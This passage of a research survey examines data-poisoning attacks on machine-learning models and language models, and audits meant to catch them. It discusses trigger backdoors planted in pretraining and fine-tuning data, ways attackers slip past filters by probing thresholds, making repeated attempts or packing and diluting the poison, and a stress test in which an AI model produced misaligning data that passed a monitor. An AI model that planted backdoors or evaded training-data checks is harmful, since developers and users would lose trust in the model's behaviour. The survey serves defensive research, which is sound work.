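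*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that any effective trigger attack on labelled data is detectable, which seems to contradict this argument. Its test relies on conformal prediction, which uses a dataset to build a set of plausible examples that contains a new example with at least a chosen probability. Suppose two independent datasets each yield a set that contains the new example at least 90% of the time. The new example should then be in both sets at least 81% of the time. If it is in both less often, the datasets can't both be independent, untampered samples.

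The two results are compatible because the theorem assumes the data source was once clean, and that assumption supplies the outside information that Khaddaj and colleagues say a detector needs. The general guarantee is also weak. It is only that a test can do better than guessing at whether someone has attacked the source, though this holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The formal definition covers attackers who alter existing examples, not those who add new ones.

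### Image filters with a clean reference

By late 2026, the best image filters no longer try to learn what is normal from the suspect data alone. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, give the defender 30 trusted clean images per class. Their filter, published in November, works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record its features h for every suspect and trusted image.
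2. For each suspect image, find the weighted average of trusted images in the same class that comes closest to it, and subtract that average. What remains is the residual, r = h − Σ α_j h_j, where h_j are the features of the trusted images and the weights α_j are positive or zero and add up to 1.
3. In each class, look for a direction in which many residuals shift together. Keep only the classes where this shift is far larger than in the others.
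4. In those classes, delete images whose residuals lie further along the shared direction than those of trusted images normally would.

Subtracting the average removes much of the ordinary variation that otherwise hides poison. Unusual clean images also have large residuals, so a large residual alone isn't suspicious. When Yang and colleagues scored images by the size of the residual instead of its direction, recall on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 70.2%.

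The new filter caught 98.6% of the poison in Qi and colleagues' adaptive Blend attack on CIFAR-10, and about as much on two other datasets. One older filter found none of the poison on CIFAR-10, and another found 41%. SPECTRE found 83%, but Yang and colleagues had given it the attacker's target class and the number of poisoned images. AGPD, a filter that examines gradients inside the network, found 97% with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. The new filter's false-positive rate was 3.57%, so it would delete roughly 1,770 other images along with 493 of the 500 poisoned ones. But AGPD found none of the poison in three other attacks on CIFAR-10, while the new filter caught at least 98% in all twelve attacks.

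This test was somewhat easier for the filter than the original one. It used 500 mislabelled images instead of 150, and Qi and colleagues had found that their attacks became easier to detect as the amount of poison grew. Their attack was also aimed at older filters, so it tests the new one against a fixed attacker. Yang and colleagues separately evaluate an attack aimed at their own filter.

An attacker might look for a weakness in step 3. Without this step, the filter would flag 47% to 63% of clean images. The step works because the attacker targets one class, which then stands out from the rest. Poison spread over many classes might raise the shift everywhere. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

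### Text that an informed reader couldn't pick out

For text, the hardest case for filtering is still the 2026 study by Draganov and colleagues, who tried eleven defences that act on the data before training. One was a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random. The others were paraphrasing, a classifier trained on samples of the poison, four filters that look for outliers in a feature space, and basic and informed versions of both a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge.

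The informed judge was given examples and a description of how the attack worked, what it promoted and which model had written the data. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poison. The informed word filter, which could compare the suspect data with a clean version of the same dataset, flagged between 4.3% and 5.4%.

Draganov and colleagues measured success by asking the trained model 50 questions about its favourite things and counting how often it named the subject the attack promoted. Models trained on clean data almost never named it. The table shows the range over four subjects.

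| Defence | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 33–80% | 36–78% |
| Informed judge | 22–66% | 32–68% |
| Paraphrasing | 8–60% | 22–52% |

Paraphrasing helped in most cases but raised the attack's success rate for one subject on the smaller model from 36% to 52%. A backdoor version of the attack, with half of the dataset poisoned, also survived the informed judge and paraphrasing.

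The change was easier to see in the trained model. When Draganov and colleagues questioned the models directly, a judge noticed something wrong in every evaluation of the ordinary attack and in 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned model. The judge did much worse on models with the backdoor.

These results show that a reader can know exactly what to look for and still be unable to pick out the poisoned examples, but they don't show that a small amount of such poison would work. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. For backdoors with an explicit trigger, earlier work found that the number matters more. This attack therefore suits a supplier who provides most of a fine-tuning dataset. Someone who could add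 only a few hundred examples would have much less effect, and a defender could weaken the attack by mixing in clean data.

### What stealth costs the attacker

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues treat damage and detectability as competing goals in their attacks on regression. Qi and colleagues found the same trade-off in experiments on a deep network. In their adaptive Blend attack, they kept the 150 mislabelled images and varied the number of correctly labelled images that carry the trigger.

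| Correctly labelled images with the trigger | Success without a filter | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

Without these images, the attack is strong but SPECTRE stops it. With 450 of them, SPECTRE finds nothing, but the attack fails nearly half the time even when there is no filter. An attacker who expects SPECTRE does best with about 200. Evasion doesn't always weaken an attack much, though, since the adaptive patch attack evaded SPECTRE completely and still succeeded 97.5% of the time.

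Stealth may also make a backdoor easier to remove after training. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that planting less poison makes a backdoor harder to detect but easier to remove. Their removal method continues training the model so that its internal features move as far as possible from those of the original, while it keeps giving the right answers on a small trusted set. Together with a new detection method, it stopped all six attacks they tested, including both of Qi and colleagues' adaptive ones, and accuracy fell by at most 2%. The trusted set was 1% of the training data for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet. An attacker who can change the model's parameters directly largely avoids the trade-off between evading detection and surviving removal.

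An attacker who controls only the data must also keep the poison hidden in a network that someone else trains. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests poison that an attacker has optimised to have nearly the same features as clean images. In its tests, the attack succeeded 80.8% of the time without a defence, but only 1.9% of the time when the defender used a training method that steers poisoned and clean images into different branches of the network. The paper's explanation is that the resemblance depends on the attacker's own training objective, which the defender doesn't use.

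Crude poison remains easy to catch in many settings. SPECTRE stopped all six ordinary attacks in Qi and colleagues' tests, and Draganov and colleagues' basic filters found every example with a planted trigger word. A filter that catches only crude poison can still be useful, because it forces the attacker to use a more demanding method. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which mislabelled poison reached a 90% success rate with 0.145% of the dataset, while poison with correct labels needed 1.5%. At those rates, an attacker who has to avoid wrong labels would need about ten times as many examples. That is a serious obstacle for a labeller or a small supplier, but much less of one for someone who provides the whole dataset.

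## Does it help to keep the audit rule secret?

The attacks that got past filters, such as those by Koh and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues, all used some knowledge of what filters measure. A defender might hope to prevent such attacks by keeping the audit method secret.

Security engineers usually advise against relying on a secret rule. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even when the enemy knows how it works, so that only the key has to be secret. Too many people handle a design for it to stay hidden for long, and replacing it takes much longer than changing a key. A secret design also gets no outside testing, and designers tend to overrate their own work, as with the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to training data with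 an audit that has a public design and a secret key.

Keeping the audit rule secret can help because an attacker who doesn't know it can't check the poison against it before submitting. They have to guess, and a wrong guess can weaken the attack, as it did when Koh and colleagues' attacker misjudged how the defender would train. But the same poison could pass five filters at once, so an attacker doesn't always need to know which one is in use.

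People who disagree about whether secrecy helps often have different secrets in mind. A defender can hide the data, the audit's random draws, or the rule itself, and the value of secrecy differs for each.

### Hiding the data

Suppose an algorithm reads 10,000 flips of a fair coin and accepts them only if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. This example, adapted from one by Blanc and colleagues, would be a poor audit, but it shows what an attacker can gain from seeing the data. Without interference, the algorithm accepts about 1% of the time. An oblivious attacker can only distort the source of the data, perhaps by biasing the coin slightly. The number of heads would still vary by about 50 either way, so the acceptance rate would stay near 1%. A sample-aware attacker can count the heads and change at most 50 flips to reach the nearest multiple of 100, so that the algorithm always accepts.

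The defender can remove this advantage by subsampling:

1. The defender collects 1,000,000 flips instead of 10,000.
2. The attacker sees them all and changes up to 0.5% of them, or 5,000.
3. The defender draws 10,000 flips at random and runs the original algorithm on those.

The attacker still influences the overall share of heads, but the exact number in the subsample now depends on chance and again varies by about 50. The acceptance rate goes back to about 1%.

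Blanc and Valiant proved that subsampling works for every algorithm and every standard kind of corruption. The difficult case is an attacker who makes the examples depend on each other. Suppose the attacker may change half of a set of fair coin flips. They can make the flips all heads or all tails, whichever takes fewer changes, and any two flips the defender draws will then match. A single biased coin can't produce all heads in some sets and all tails in others, but an oblivious attacker could get the same result by choosing at random between a source that always gives heads and one that always gives tails. Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, a random mixture of oblivious attacks can closely imitate any sample-aware attack. A mixture can't do more damage than the worst attack in it, so some oblivious attack must be about as harmful as the sample-aware one.

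#### What the larger sample costs

If the original algorithm uses n examples, the proof requires a sample of size

m = O(n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴)

Here ε is the most that any measured success rate may differ between the two situations, and d is the number of values an example can have after the attack, including its original value. For an attacker who can only delete examples, d is 2. If the constant omitted by the O notation were 1, a defender with 50,000 examples who was guarding against deletions and accepted an ε of 0.1 could run only algorithms that use fewer than two examples.

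The theorem requires much more data than the coin example did because it has to cover every possible algorithm. Some increase is still unavoidable. Suppose a defender wants to estimate how many different values a source produces, out of a possible million, when all of them are equally common. The defender can estimate this from repeats in the data, and roughly 1,000 examples are enough against an oblivious attacker who deletes data. A sample-aware attacker can delete the few repeats, so the defender then needs roughly a million examples. For a standard test of whether the mean of bell-shaped data is zero, the defender needs 1,000 examples against an oblivious attacker and at least about 10,000 against a sample-aware one.

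*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies another task, close to an audit, in which a defender must decide which of two known distributions a batch came from. It finds that the defender needs comparable sample sizes against both kinds of attacker, after a slight rescaling of the share of data they corrupt.

In 2021, Blanc and colleagues proved the equivalence for attackers who only add examples and for algorithms that use the data only through averages over many examples. Those algorithms don't even need subsampling. To their knowledge, every statistical algorithm proved robust to adversarial noise could be written in that form. They left the general case as a conjecture and named attackers who delete examples as the next step. They also showed that if any modified algorithm can cancel the attacker's advantage from seeing the sample, subsampling can too,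 using at most about the square of the number of examples that the modified algorithm needs.

Blanc and Valiant settled the conjecture for data with a finite number of possible values. When the number is infinite, they report an exception from *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025). The exception is a learning task that can be solved with a finite sample when an oblivious attacker adds examples, but not with any finite sample when the attacker is sample-aware.

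All of this is about whether the attacker sees the data, not whether it knows the rule. Both attackers know the algorithm, and the sample-aware one also knows that the defender will subsample. Neither knows which examples the defender will draw. If the draw leaked in the coin example, the attacker could make all 5,000 changes among the 10,000 flips that count, when 50 would be enough. Subsampling therefore replaces the secrecy of the dataset with the secrecy of a random draw, which the defender makes after the attacker has finished.

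### Hiding the random draws

Randomness can also protect a learner against targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the model to be wrong about one particular input. In the standard threat model, the attacker sees both the training set and the target input, then changes up to a fraction η of the training examples.

The learner doesn't need randomness if one of the rules it considers is always right. For that case, *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives a deterministic method much like Levine and Feizi's voting, which splits the training data into about 7ηn parts. Its error is at most a constant times dη, and no learner can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. For linear classifiers, d is the number of features plus one.

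Real data is usually noisy, so no rule is always right, and a deterministic learner can then do very badly. Suppose the training set is 10,000 flips of a coin and the learner has to predict one more flip. The obvious method is to predict whichever side came up more often. If the coin is fair, nobody can do better than a 50% error rate. But the count of heads will usually be within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows the answer and can change 1% of the flips can usually push the majority to the wrong side, making the learner wrong about 98% of the time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every deterministic learner, there is some data source on which an attacker can force the error to roughly twice the best achievable rate, which is close to 100% when the best achievable rate is close to 50%.

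#### A random subsample of the flips

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that randomness removes this weakness. For the coin, the learner can take a majority vote over about 1/η randomly chosen flips. The table gives approximate error rates for different numbers of flips.

| Flips the learner uses | Fair coin, 1% of flips changed | Coin with 60% heads, no poison |
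|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 98% | 40% |
| 101 at random | 58% | 40% |
| 1 at random | 51% | 48% |

The attacker's 100 changes put only about one altered flip into a subsample of 101, which can change the result only when the vote was nearly tied. Using a single flip is even harder to attack, but one flip is weak evidence of which way a coin is biased.

For more general problems, a vote over a small subsample may be unstable, so Chornomaz and colleagues choose a rule at random instead. From a list of K candidates, the learner picks rule h with probability proportional to exp(−t L(h)), where L(h) is the rule's error rate on the training data and a larger t gives more weight to rules with low error. Changing a share η of the data changes each L(h) by at most η, and therefore multiplies each rule's probability by at most e^(2tη). A smaller t makes the choice more stable but can increase the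 error by as much as (ln K)/t. Setting t = √(ln K / η) makes both the effect of the changed data and the added error of order √(η ln K).

A further step reduces an infinite set of rules to a finite list. The excess error (the error beyond that of the best rule) is then of order √(dη), apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can do much better. To halve it, the defender therefore has to cut the poison to a quarter of its original amount.

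These results show how the error grows, but they give no useful guarantee for most datasets. The proved upper limit on the excess error is 36√(dη) × ln(e/(dη)), which is above 100% unless dη is below about four in a million. The proved lower limit is √(dη)/36. For a linear classifier with 1,000 features, dη is about 1 when 0.1% of the data is poisoned, which puts the upper limit far above 100%. The true damage can be much smaller than the upper limit, as in the coin example.

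#### Do the random bits have to stay hidden?

*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) had already raised the question of whether a learner could stay safe if the attacker saw its random bits. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that it can, even though an attacker who knows the bits in effect faces a deterministic learner, which we would expect to fail badly.

Their construction uses one public random number r between 0 and 1. For each input, the learner calculates the probability P that the original, secretly randomised learner would answer "heads", and answers "heads" if r is at most P. In the coin example, P is about 0.50 on average without poison, and the attacker can lower it to about 0.42. If the next flip is heads, the learner is right whatever the attacker does when r is 0.2, but the attacker can make it answer wrongly when r is 0.45. Averaged over all values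 of r, the error rate is 58%, the same as when the draw was secret.

Knowing r doesn't help the attacker, because the best attack for every r is to push P as far as possible in the wrong direction. However, the theorem assumes that the data source was fixed before r was drawn and that the target was chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the target after seeing r would look for an input whose P is barely on the right side of r. The defender should therefore draw a new r for each training run.

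Many audits lack this property, because an attacker who knew their random draw would act differently. In the earlier game with two tests, a leaked draw doubled the expected damage. Subsampling also fails if the attacker knows the draw.

The keyed audit by Cheng and colleagues is another example. It uses the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every number in a new batch with every number in a trusted batch and counts how often the new number is larger. If both batches have the same source, this should happen about half the time. An attacker can pass this test with numbers that look nothing like the trusted ones. Cheng and colleagues compared a million values from a bell curve centred on 0 with a million values that were all either −15 or 15. The extreme values were larger in half the comparisons, so the test found no sign of a difference (p = 0.99).

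Squaring every number first would expose the attack, because −15 and 15 both become 225, far above nearly all the squared trusted values, but cubing would not, because it keeps the numbers in the same order. The audit therefore transforms both batches with new secret random polynomials each time it is used, and combines the results. In simulations with batches of 50 numbers and nine polynomials, the combined test reliably flagged four versions of the attack and had little effect on honest data.

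This is only a small demonstration. The poison made up the whole batch, and Cheng and colleagues had designed it against the unkeyed test. Their key was also weak. For simplicity, they used polynomials up to the fourth power, with coefficients drawn from −1, 0 and 1. Adding a constant or reversing all the signs doesn't affect the test, which leaves only 39 distinct polynomials. An attacker who knew the design could look for poison that passes all 39. A real audit would need a much larger set of transformations, and Kerckhoffs's principle would require testing it against an attacker who knows the set.

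### Learning the rule by trial and error

A defender can make a new random draw for every audit, but the rule often stays the same for months, so attackers have time to learn it. Suppose a filter removes every example whose distance from the class average exceeds a secret threshold, and the attacker knows only that the threshold is between 0 and 100. They submit an example at 50. If it passes, the threshold is at least 50, and they try 75. Each test halves the range, so ten tests locate the threshold to within 0.1. If the secret is which of five known filters the defender uses, three well-chosen tests could be enough to identify it.

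An audit rule is harder to keep secret than a cipher key. Cryptographers design a cipher so that its output reveals nothing useful about the key, but every audit verdict reveals something about where the audit's boundary lies. A filter whose threshold changes at random reveals less. After many trials, the attacker knows how likely an example at each distance is to pass, but still can't predict the next threshold. A defender with a good mixed strategy could have published those probabilities anyway.

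An attacker can also succeed without working out the rule. If each attempt has a chance p of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If an audit catches 95% of attempts, an attacker who makes 45 has about a 90% chance of getting at least one through. If the rule is fixed, the attacker can then reuse whatever passed. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) found, in a deliberately one-sided stress test at Anthropic, that an AI model with a training-data monitor to practise against could, given enough attempts, produce misaligning data that passed it.

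An attacker may be able to infer the audit's verdicts even if they are never announced. Cheng and colleagues warn that their scheme assumes nobody can use the model until training is over. An attacker who can alternate between submitting data and querying the model can tell from a change in its behaviour that the poison got through. This is a particular risk for systems that keep learning from the public, as Tay and Gmail's spam filter did.

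### Limits on submissions and delayed verdicts

A defender can slow this learning by accepting fewer submissions or by taking longer to reveal the verdicts. Neither measure has much effect without the other. Suppose the defender in the threshold example releases verdicts once a month. An attacker who can submit only one example a month needs ten months to find the threshold to within 0.1, but one who can submit several examples at different distances learns more each month.

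| Examples per month | Months needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 |
| 31 | 2 |
| 999 | 1 |

Delaying feedback to the attacker is weak protection for web data. Someone who posts in comment sections may have to wait months for a new model, but nothing limits how many posts they make, and one model can reveal whether many of them got past the audit. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can limit each customer's jobs, but customers expect to hear quickly whether a job went through. The company also has to prevent one person from getting around the limit by opening many accounts. Provenance helps because the defender can set limits per verified source instead of per account.

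The defender can also give less informative verdicts. One verdict on a batch of 1,000 examples reveals much less about the rule than 1,000 separate verdicts. However, honest contributors can't correct a mistake if nobody tells them which example caused the problem.

A defender who picks the audit rule at random has to decide how often to draw a new one. Suppose a given kind of poisoned document passes half of all draws, and the attacker needs 250 documents in the training set. If one draw covers the whole dataset, near-identical documents pass or fail together, and the attack works half the time. If the defender draws separately for each document, an attacker who submits 250 gets only about 125 through, but one who submits somewhat more than 500 will almost certainly succeed. Separate draws are therefore better only if the defender can limit how many documents an attacker submits.

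None of these measures helps if the attacker can test poisoned data against the same filter elsewhere. If a developer uses a publicly released filter unchanged, the attacker can run their own copy on as many examples as they like and see immediately which ones pass.

### Which secrets are worth keeping

The random draw is the most valuable secret and the easiest to keep. It has to stay secret only until the attacker can no longer change the data, and the defender can replace it simply by drawing again. In the examples above, a secret draw cut a targeted attack's success rate from 98% to 58% and halved the expected damage in the game with two tests. The defender should make the draw after the data is final, from a set of options too varied for one kind of poison to pass them all.

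Hiding the data helps less in principle, because a defender with enough extra data doesn't need to hide it. But the theorem requires far more extra data than most defenders can get, so a hospital or company with a small private dataset still has good reason to protect it. That protection ends once the data leaks, because the defender can't replace the data as they would a key. Developers who train on public web crawls don't have this protection, since attackers can already see the data.

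How much secrecy helps depends on how many verdicts the attacker can get. A secret threshold may stay hidden through ten verdicts, which could take a closely controlled supplier most of a year to collect, or someone with an automated account an afternoon. A defender can gain time by changing the threshold before an attacker is likely to find it, but should choose a rule that still works once the attacker knows it. If the aim is deterrence, the defender should even announce how often audits happen, as in the inspection game.

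## Can an audit find a few hundred examples in a huge corpus?

An audit can catch only the documents it examines, and the corpora used to train large language models are too big for anyone to read in full. How much this matters depends on how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. Earlier research on pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from general text, stated the amount as a share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 100 million documents, that would be 100,000 poisoned documents, and an auditor who read 3,000 documents at random would have a 95% chance of reading at least one of them.

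### 250 documents, whatever the size of the corpus

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, at least for simple backdoors. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. The two smaller sizes also had runs with half and twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

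The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

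Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, the attacker poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. A formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to these results implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset and about 34 in the larger.

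Anthropic's own summary limits the figure of 250 to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, though. The number also depends on training settings. In one set of fine-tuning runs, the attack needed between 20 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model. A backdoor also may not last. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German one, and brief training on German questions with English answers nearly removed it. A real defender couldn't count on the second remedy, because writing those examples requires knowing what the attacker planted.

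Other kinds of poisoning do depend on the share of data that is poisoned, as Draganov and colleagues found for their attack on fine-tuning. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which each training example affects one of many features. When there are about as many features as examples, the poisoned share determines the proportion of features that receive any poison. An attacker who wants to damage a model broadly may therefore need more poison as the corpus grows, even if one who wants a narrow backdoor doesn't.

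#### A harder behaviour

The closest follow-up from 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, is a harder test. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used a clean pipeline to turn them into agents that operate a computer's command line. The planted behaviour, running a command chosen by the attacker, had to survive all the later training. An attack counted as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

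With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.7% of the time when the trigger could occur in an ordinary request, but only 10.5% of the time when it was a rare string hidden in other text. Success with the ordinary trigger rose steadily with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison for the rare string to 2,500 documents, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 20.0% in a matching run with the full amount.

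Ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed had almost no effect here, but these documents were short. All 2,500 together held about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier 250. The low figure also comes from a single run, and because the corpus size never changed, we can't tell whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters for this behaviour. I would not take the result as reassurance about larger models, because success rose steeply with model size.

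### Reading a random sample

Suppose an auditor reads a randomly chosen fraction π of the corpus and recognises every poisoned document on sight. If the corpus contains k of them, the chance of meeting at least one is

1 − (1 − π)^k

If a corpus contains k = 250 poisoned documents, a random sample must cover about π = 1.2% of the corpus to have a 95% chance of including at least one. For a corpus of 100 million documents, that is 1.2 million documents. A person who read one document a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about ten years to read them.

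It is too generous to assume that the auditor recognises every poisoned document they read. If they recognise each one with probability r, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − rπ)^k, and the number of documents they must read for the same chance grows by a factor of about 1/r.

| Poisoned documents the reader recognises | Reading needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| All | 1.2 million |
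| Half | 2.4 million |
| One in ten | 12 million |
| One in a hundred | The whole corpus gives only 92% |

Even this table is optimistic, because it assumes the reader has an independent chance of catching each poisoned document. Poisoned documents from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a reader who misses the first may miss them all. If "one in ten" means a 10% chance that the reader can recognise this attacker's style at all, reading more documents can't raise the chance of success above 10%.

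Finding one poisoned document also leaves nearly all the others in place. A 1.2% sample contains, on average, three of the 250. In the gibberish experiments, 100 documents were too few for the attack to work, so an auditor relying on reading alone would have to remove at least 150 to disable it. To be 95% sure of removing that many, the auditor would have to read about 65% of the corpus, again assuming they recognize every poisoned document they read.

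Finding one poisoned document is much more useful if it leads to the rest. Backdoor documents usually contain the trigger, so an auditor who spots a strange phrase can search the whole corpus for it. This works badly when the trigger is ordinary text, because the search also returns clean documents. An auditor can use provenance records to find everything else from the same source, but not 249 other documents that the attacker posted on unrelated sites under different names.

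### A million false alarms

Software can examine every document instead of a sample, but it raises false alarms. In the same corpus of 100 million documents, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about a million clean documents and at most 250 poisoned ones, so at most about one flagged document in 4,000 would be poisoned. Checking them all at one a minute would take a person working full time more than eight years. For a flagged document to have even odds of being poisoned, the filter could flag no more than one clean document in 400,000.

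In theory, an audit can find a few hundred poisoned examples in a huge corpus by applying several filters in sequence, for example, if each filter catches 90% of the poison, flags 1% of clean documents, and makes its mistakes independently of the others.

| Filters a document must fail | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 225 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 203 |
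| 3 | 100 | 182 |

One person could review a hundred false alarms in an afternoon. But the three filters are unlikely to be independent, since a bad translation or a page of garbled code may trigger all of them. An attacker who gets past one filter may also get past the others, as Koh and colleagues did with their poison.

A developer could also delete everything the filter flags without checking it. Losing 1% of a web corpus is tolerable, since ordinary quality filters already discard far more, so false positives matter much less than recall. If the filter catches 90% of 250 poisoned documents, 25 remain, which is well below the number that failed in the gibberish experiments. But the attacker can respond by planting 2,500, so that 250 survive. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, this means trying about 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000, which is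 more work, but the work is automated. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would need near-perfect recall.

Quality filters can't replace an audit. Graf and colleagues found that planted comments didn't lower a page's quality as measured by the filtering pipeline, so the pipeline wouldn't single out those pages for removal.

### Packing the poison into fewer places

The sampling formula gives the attacker a reason to make k small. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, work this out for a client who sends fine-tuning data to a cloud provider and can't see what the provider does with it. Here the provider is the attacker, and the audit samples pieces of computation instead of documents:

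1. The provider divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps.
2. During training, it sends the client hashes of the numbers at the edges of each block.
3. Afterwards, the client chooses some blocks, and secure hardware repeats their calculations and compares the results with the record.

The hashes commit the provider to its story before it learns which blocks the client will check. If it swapped in poisoned data, any affected input block gives it away, because the data no longer matches what the client supplied. A reader of web documents has nothing like this certainty. (The check is also blind to poison that was in the client's own dataset from the start.)

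Since checking a block always reveals whether it was tampered with, the provider's best plan is to tamper with as few blocks as possible. This makes the audit much less likely to find any of them.

| Blocks containing poison | Share of blocks to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 1 | 95% |

In one of Jin and colleagues' calculations, the provider replaces 10% of 2,048 training examples. If the provider packs the replacements together, they fit into two blocks, and a random check of 20% of all blocks catches them only 35.9% of the time. Halving the block length spreads the same poison across four blocks and raises the detection rate to 59.0%.

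The client does much better by checking only the blocks that take in training examples, since poisoned data has to enter there. About one block in eight does this, so a budget of 10% of all blocks covers most of them. Detection rises to 97.8% with the longer blocks and 99.9% with the shorter ones. Packing may also weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues found that when poisoned examples were crowded into the same batches, the model needed more of them to learn the planted behaviour, perhaps because it was trained on them in fewer separate steps.

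#### Sampling a corpus by source

For a web corpus, packing helps the attacker only if the auditor samples in large units. If all 250 poisoned documents are on one website, an auditor who picks whole websites at random and reads them in full has only one poisoned unit to find (k = 1). Sampling individual documents instead brings k back to 250, no matter which sites the poisoned documents are on.

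An auditor can also read a few documents from every source. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 sites with 1,000 documents each. Reading 11 documents from each site means reading 1.1 million. If one site holds all 250 poisoned documents, the chance of catching at least one is about 96%. If the attacker spreads them over 250 sites, the chance is about 94%, so the attacker gains little by choosing one plan over the other.

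Knowing who can write to a source reduces the reading more. If strangers could have planted text in only 5 million of the 100 million documents, the auditor needs to read about 60,000 documents instead of 1.2 million for a 95% chance of finding poison. An attacker who learns this will look for a way into the other 95 million. The auditor can hedge by still reading 1.2 million documents, half from each part. This would almost certainly find poison in the exposed part and would have about an 80% chance of finding it in the rest.

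### Poison that works only after mixing

An auditor who suspects a particular batch, such as 5,000 examples from a new supplier, would naturally fine-tune a small model on that batch alone and see whether it misbehaves. This test could miss the poison, because poison isn't always strongest undiluted. The poison in *Homeopathic Learning*, by Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, did little until they mixed it with clean examples of the same kind.

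Their main experiment used lists of numbers from a model told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list included the name Michael. After fine-tuning on 5,000 of these examples and 100,000 clean lists from requests without that name, a model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poison alone for as many steps produced no German, so longer training wasn't the reason. Without clean data, even twenty times as much poison produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

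The effect appeared in quite different settings:

| Planted behaviour | Rate with poison alone | Rate after adding clean data |
|---|---|---|
| A 19th-century persona, from outdated bird names | At most 10% | 72–77% |
| Misaligned answers, from examples of cheating on tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading marked digits as 7, in an image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the second row, clean examples replaced some of the poison, so the dataset stayed the same size. The untrained model's rate was 4.3%.

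Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with a small regression model. Let n_p be the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The share of the behaviour that the trigger calls up is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. A name is a small part of a prompt, so c is much larger than a. If we take a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, but adding any number of unrelated ones doesn't change it. The formula doesn't cover everything, since one of the models learned German from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

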